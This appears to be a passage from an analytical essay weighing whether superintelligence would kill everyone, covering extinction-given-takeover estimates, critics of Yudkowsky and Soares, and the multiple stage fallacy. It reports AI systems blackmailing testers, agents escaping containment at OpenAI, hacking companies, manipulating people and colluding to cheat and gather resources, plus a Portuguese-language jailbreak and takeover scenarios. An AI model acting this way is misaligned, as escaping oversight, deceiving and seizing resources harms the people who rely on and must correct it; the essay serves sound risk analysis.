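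A commenter on Greenblatt's notes offers a better defense of the literal claim. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping the humans.

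A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let an AI spend a share *s* of its resources on people and the rest on its main aim, and let *w* be the small weight it gives to people. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, it maximises

(1 − s) + ws,

and for any *w* below 1 the best share is zero. If returns diminish steeply, it might instead maximise

log(1 − s) + w log(s),

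and the best share is w/(1 + w), which is almost exactly *w*. A weight of one billionth then earns a billionth of all resources, which by Christiano's estimate is enough to keep people alive. The same faint preference saves everyone in the second case and nobody in the first.

Greenblatt has in mind an AI so unwilling to harm beings that already exist that it would accept small losses to avoid doing so, however many resources it has. He says this doesn't assume diminishing returns. He argues that even people who try to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that humans are a single example, and that this kind of indifference to scale would cripple an advanced mind in other ways. A weak preference might also favour a different use of Earth, such as filling it with some other intelligent life. Greenblatt replies that an AI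 could do that and still house people elsewhere using few resources.

The disagreement is over whether an AI would devote a small share of its resources to its weak preferences or use everything for its stronger ones. No experiment has settled this, because no AI has controlled resources on that scale. For "everyone will die" to hold, any concern for people must almost always be overridden or distorted in AIs that take over, while the critics need only a fair chance that some concern survives.

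### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 the think tank RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. The study's lead author wrote in Scientific American that the team began as sceptics and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but not impossible.

The difficulty of killing everyone matters most while people can still fight back. A commenter defending *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, notes that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. The RAND result is therefore a reason to doubt that a takeover would begin with extinction. It is weaker evidence against extinction from later industrial expansion, the largest item in Greenblatt's estimate.

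### Two probabilities

The chance that everyone dies, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence and that extinction comes through a takeover, is the product of two numbers:

P(everyone dies) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover).

Suppose two people both put the chance of a takeover at 90%. One accepts Greenblatt's original 25% for extinction after a takeover, which makes the overall chance of extinction 90% × 25% = 22.5%. The other thinks 95% is right, which makes it 90% × 95% = 85.5%. Only the second person expects everyone to die, though the two agree about nearly everything in the book except its last step.

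Public estimates rarely separate the chance of a takeover from the chance that it leads to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That figure also includes the chance that somebody builds a dangerous enough AI in that time. A person could reach about 10.5% by giving a takeover in that period a 42% chance and extinction after it 25%, or by giving them 11% and 95%. The first person thinks a takeover is almost four times as likely as the second does, yet both report about the same figure. More evidence for a takeover could not bring the first person round to the book's view, because even a certain takeover would leave their chance of extinction at 25%.

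## The charge of overconfidence

Many critics of the book believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and object mainly to how sure Yudkowsky and Soares are. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Critics reply that the book's argument cannot support such a figure, that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong before, and that nobody can test the claim until it is too late.

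### What the argument leaves open

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of the book but finds two premises that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, which rules out a vastly better ChatGPT that answers questions and has no further goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. That is a question of policy, and the extinction claim could be true whether or not waiting makes sense. The premise about goals matters more to the claim, because an AI with no goals would have no reason to take over.

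Piper doesn't doubt that a superintelligence with its own goals could defeat humanity, and compares human plans for containing one to five-year-olds staging a cookie raid. Piper guesses that the companies will end up with AIs that are superintelligent only in some respects, but points out that the companies want AI employees that act independently. They are therefore at least trying to build AIs with their own goals. After reading the book, Piper was as unsure as before whether people can shape an AI's wants well enough to survive.

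Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that near-certainty about extinction requires a sudden jump in AI ability. In Collier's view, the claim that humanity gets just one attempt holds only if existing AIs are too different from superintelligence for researchers to learn anything by studying them. If ability grows continuously, even fast, researchers get more than one attempt. Yet the book spends only two sentences of its introduction on the idea of a sudden jump.

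Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't require a jump. If astronomers spot an asteroid late, humanity has one chance to deflect it, however much engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft. Like Yudkowsky's dragon, the asteroid shows that practice cannot give humanity a second attempt, but it doesn't show that the first attempt will almost always fail.

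In the comments, Clara Collier withdrew her wording about an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, but kept her point about a jump. She cited the book's story of an AI called Sable, which thinks for sixteen hours overnight and finds a workable escape plan. Another commenter saw no jump there, because earlier AIs had similar thoughts and lacked only the ability to act on them. The commenter added that safeguards often fail in ways their designers did not foresee. In 2024, for example, users found that asking in Portuguese helped get forbidden answers from chatbots that had learned to refuse in English.

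Collier answered that plenty of safeguards have also worked, so past failures are a reason for great care but do not make failure inevitable. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need slow rounds of real experiments. She would accept a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

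Kraus, too, thinks the outcome depends on open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds superintelligence. Kraus argues that engineers can pause training, test the results and make changes, which nobody could do with natural selection, the book's main analogy for training. Cheap AIs could also watch a powerful one for signs of plotting. Kraus finds the world in Sable's story oddly passive, since Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague that Sable starts. But Kraus adds that none of this proves the sceptics right, because "uncertainty cuts both ways".

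The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example. He wants many partial measures at once, and fears the book will lead people to think everything except a ban is futile. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that present safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that all safety work will be insufficient, including work done with extra time and help from capable AIs.

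Rob Bensinger had also taken MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI, but in a later exchange with Buck Shlegeris he accepted that he had been overconfident in that reading. Shlegeris repeated his objection that the book does not justify its central claim. Bensinger thinks agreement on policy matters far more than "whether the risk is more like 20-50% or more like 'oh no'". That is a good reason for the two sides to work together, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question.

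In a later note, apparently about MacAskill's review, Harms conceded that types of misalignment differ in an important way. An AI with somewhat wrong goals might still be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it. If training naturally produced roughly corrigible AIs, slow and careful work might make them fully so. Harms does not expect training to produce even roughly corrigible AIs, but says imagining that it could makes the hopes of people like Collier easier to understand.

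The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks their statement is probably true and rewrites the title as "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies." He still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would be very unwise.

### Multiplying the steps

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, the lowest estimate from a reviewer who takes the danger seriously. In the calculation, which Harms quotes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he lists five things that could prevent disaster and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

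| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| An AI misbehaves badly in time for people to shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Disaster requires all five to fail, so he multiplies the last column:

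0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

This method quickly lowers even a pessimist's estimate. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give 33%. To reach the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave Roose, a five-step argument would need to average 99.9% per step.

Yudkowsky named this way of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years ago, and Harms repeats his three complaints. One is that people do not adjust their estimates enough from one step to the next. If ordinary training has failed, for instance, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, so better methods are also more likely to fail. Raising the chance that those methods fail from 30% to 70% would increase his total from 2.6% to about 6%.

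People also overlook other routes to the same end. Bentham's Bulldog does count some of these separately, with about 8% for extinction or disempowerment through other uses of AI, such as deliberate misuse. Finally, people tend to choose middling probabilities for anything unfamiliar, so a long enough list of steps makes any event look unlikely. Harms shows that the same habit can produce a frightening answer. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligence separately in each of the next hundred years, and someone guesses 99% for every year. The chance of at least one fatal year is then

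1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

though the person has learned nothing about AI.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that his percentages already account for the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Both points are fair. Multiplication is valid if the conditional probabilities are right, so the dispute is over whether 30% or 70% is the better guess at each step.

The book's central claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present techniques and understanding, so his 2.6% is not an estimate of it. Assuming that superintelligence is built removes the first row. Better alignment methods would arguably break the condition about present techniques and understanding, and so would a shutdown that lasted until researchers had solved the problem. This leaves the second and fifth rows, and 0.3 × 0.8 is 24%. By his own figures, the central claim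 has up to a 24% chance of being true, and somewhat less if some of the disasters he counts leave survivors. That is about nine times his headline figure, but still far below the certainty that "will" implies.

Yudkowsky and Soares's more basic answer is that a person can be unsure of every step and still be sure of the outcome. Anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to Stockfish at chess without predicting a single move. Similarly, they think it is easy to predict that everyone will die, but hard to predict the timing or whether one AI or many will dominate. The book's story about Sable describes one of many possible routes that "all lead to the same place". If they are right, blocking one route would not prevent extinction, because events would follow another.

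The beginner's defeat is an easy call because people have watched programs like Stockfish win a huge number of games, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence act. Some of the disputed steps also affect the outcome as well as the route to it, since an AI that training had made safe would lead to a different outcome.

Harms also rejects the charge itself, saying the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, but does not tell readers how confident to be in that claim. Harms thinks non-experts who finish it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares have made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave anyone so sure. The distinction is sound, but it concedes a lot. If the book cannot justify near-certainty for its readers, Yudkowsky and Soares must base their own on something else, which Harms says is years of searching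 for solutions and finding none. Readers cannot inspect that work, so they can only judge how far to trust the people who did it.

### Yudkowsky's record

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer compares this with other failed alarms, such as Malthus's warnings about population and the Y2K computer bug, but accepts that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

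Failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence than they look, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because he confidently gave a date for the end of the world and was wrong. The distinction between easy and hard calls is a partial defence, since the forecast failed on timing and the book gives no dates. But the younger Yudkowsky evidently did not recognise timing as a hard call, so he may also be wrong about which calls are easy now.

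Collier also lists mistakes by Yudkowsky that are closer to the subject. For years he doubted that neural networks had much potential, as he has since admitted. He also expected AIs to go from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein in almost no time, but they have spent years in between. Collier is bothered most that his conclusion never changed. In 2006 he thought programmers would write AIs by hand and the AIs' values would warp as they improved themselves. He now bases much of the case on engineers growing AIs through opaque training, and he still expects everyone to die.

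An unchanged conclusion is suspicious if it depended on facts that have since changed. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that theirs never did, because superintelligence is dangerous however people build it. Collier replies that they should then stop using facts about current training as evidence. In defense of MIRI's record, Duncan Sabien, who supports the book, says that MIRI spent years predicting deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended, and that all of these have now appeared. If so, MIRI has been better at predicting how AIs go wrong than at predicting when or by what methods people would build them. That is a reason to take its warnings about misalignment seriously, but it offers little support for 99.5%, because the predictions that came true are about AIs that have not taken over and killed people.

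### Whether anyone can test the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The three write for Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about today's AIs, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They think the book's theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens even though millions of people use AIs every day.

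Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendly behaviour weak evidence of its underlying goals, because companies train chatbots to act friendly whatever those goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, helps to show who is right:

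odds of misalignment afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour if misaligned) / P(behaviour if aligned).

Suppose an aligned AI behaves well in 99% of tests, and a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over behaves well in 95%. A good result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 95/99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. A bad result multiplies them by 5/1, or five. Many good results would normally add up to strong evidence of alignment, but an AI that behaves well for strategic reasons might do so in every test. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore legitimately treat bad behaviour as more informative than good behaviour. But this calculation doesn't supply the odds of misalignment before any testing. People trust the cookies because they have long experience of co-workers, and nobody has such experience of superintelligence.

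The two sides also read the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as Claude blackmailing people in a test and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. S.K., a critic who annotated the essay point by point, cites stranger behaviour, such as a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also notes that human drives are little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. The difference could matter a great deal for literal extinction, because an AI with recognisably human drives might be cruel but seems more likely than an alien one to want some people around.

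Barnett and colleagues also deny that humanity gets only one attempt. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage, during which people can find and correct problems. They note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Critics of the book face the same difficulty with testing. Somebody who expects AIs to misbehave occasionally until they are superintelligent, and to be safe afterwards, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about everything that anyone will observe beforehand, so no earlier evidence can decide between them. But most critics also disagree with them about whether training gives AIs the goals that developers intend, and whether safeguards for one generation work on the next. Evidence on those questions arrives every year, but nobody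 can safely test whether everyone would die after a takeover.

### What happened in 2026

On 16 September 2026, a year after the book was published, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien reviewed what had happened since. According to their review, Anthropic had a model called Mythos by the spring that could hack as well as a national government. In May, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. They also say that OpenAI only partly admitted this at the end of July, and that the full story, which emerged in August, was much worse.

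This is strong evidence for two of the book's premises, that capable AIs pursue goals persistently and that current training does not reliably give them the intended goals. Mythos is also some evidence that humans would lose a conflict, since hacking is an obvious way to gain power. But breaking into companies is far less than defeating humanity, and none of these events is evidence about whether anyone would survive a takeover.

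Kraus found it implausible that a company and the wider world would overlook a dangerous AI as they do in Sable's story. The delay at OpenAI makes that part more believable. But the agents were caught while people could still study them and respond, which is what Collier and other believers in gradual progress hope for. It is less clear whether people will respond strongly enough. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance that an early scare would lead to a shutdown, but companies kept building after this one.

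Some AI companies' own staff have warned that AI could kill everyone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030, according to Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. The estimate in the Tom's Hardware headline is Evan Hubinger's. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger evidently means literal extinction but is not nearly certain it will happen.

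Even Soares is much less certain of the claim when it includes a date. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. That figure depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence within those ten years, which the book treats as hard to predict.

Although Shlegeris criticized the book, he gave a warning in November 2026 with a much shorter timeline. Wennerberg quotes him as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life for his readers, by killing or enslaving them or through collateral damage such as a major war.
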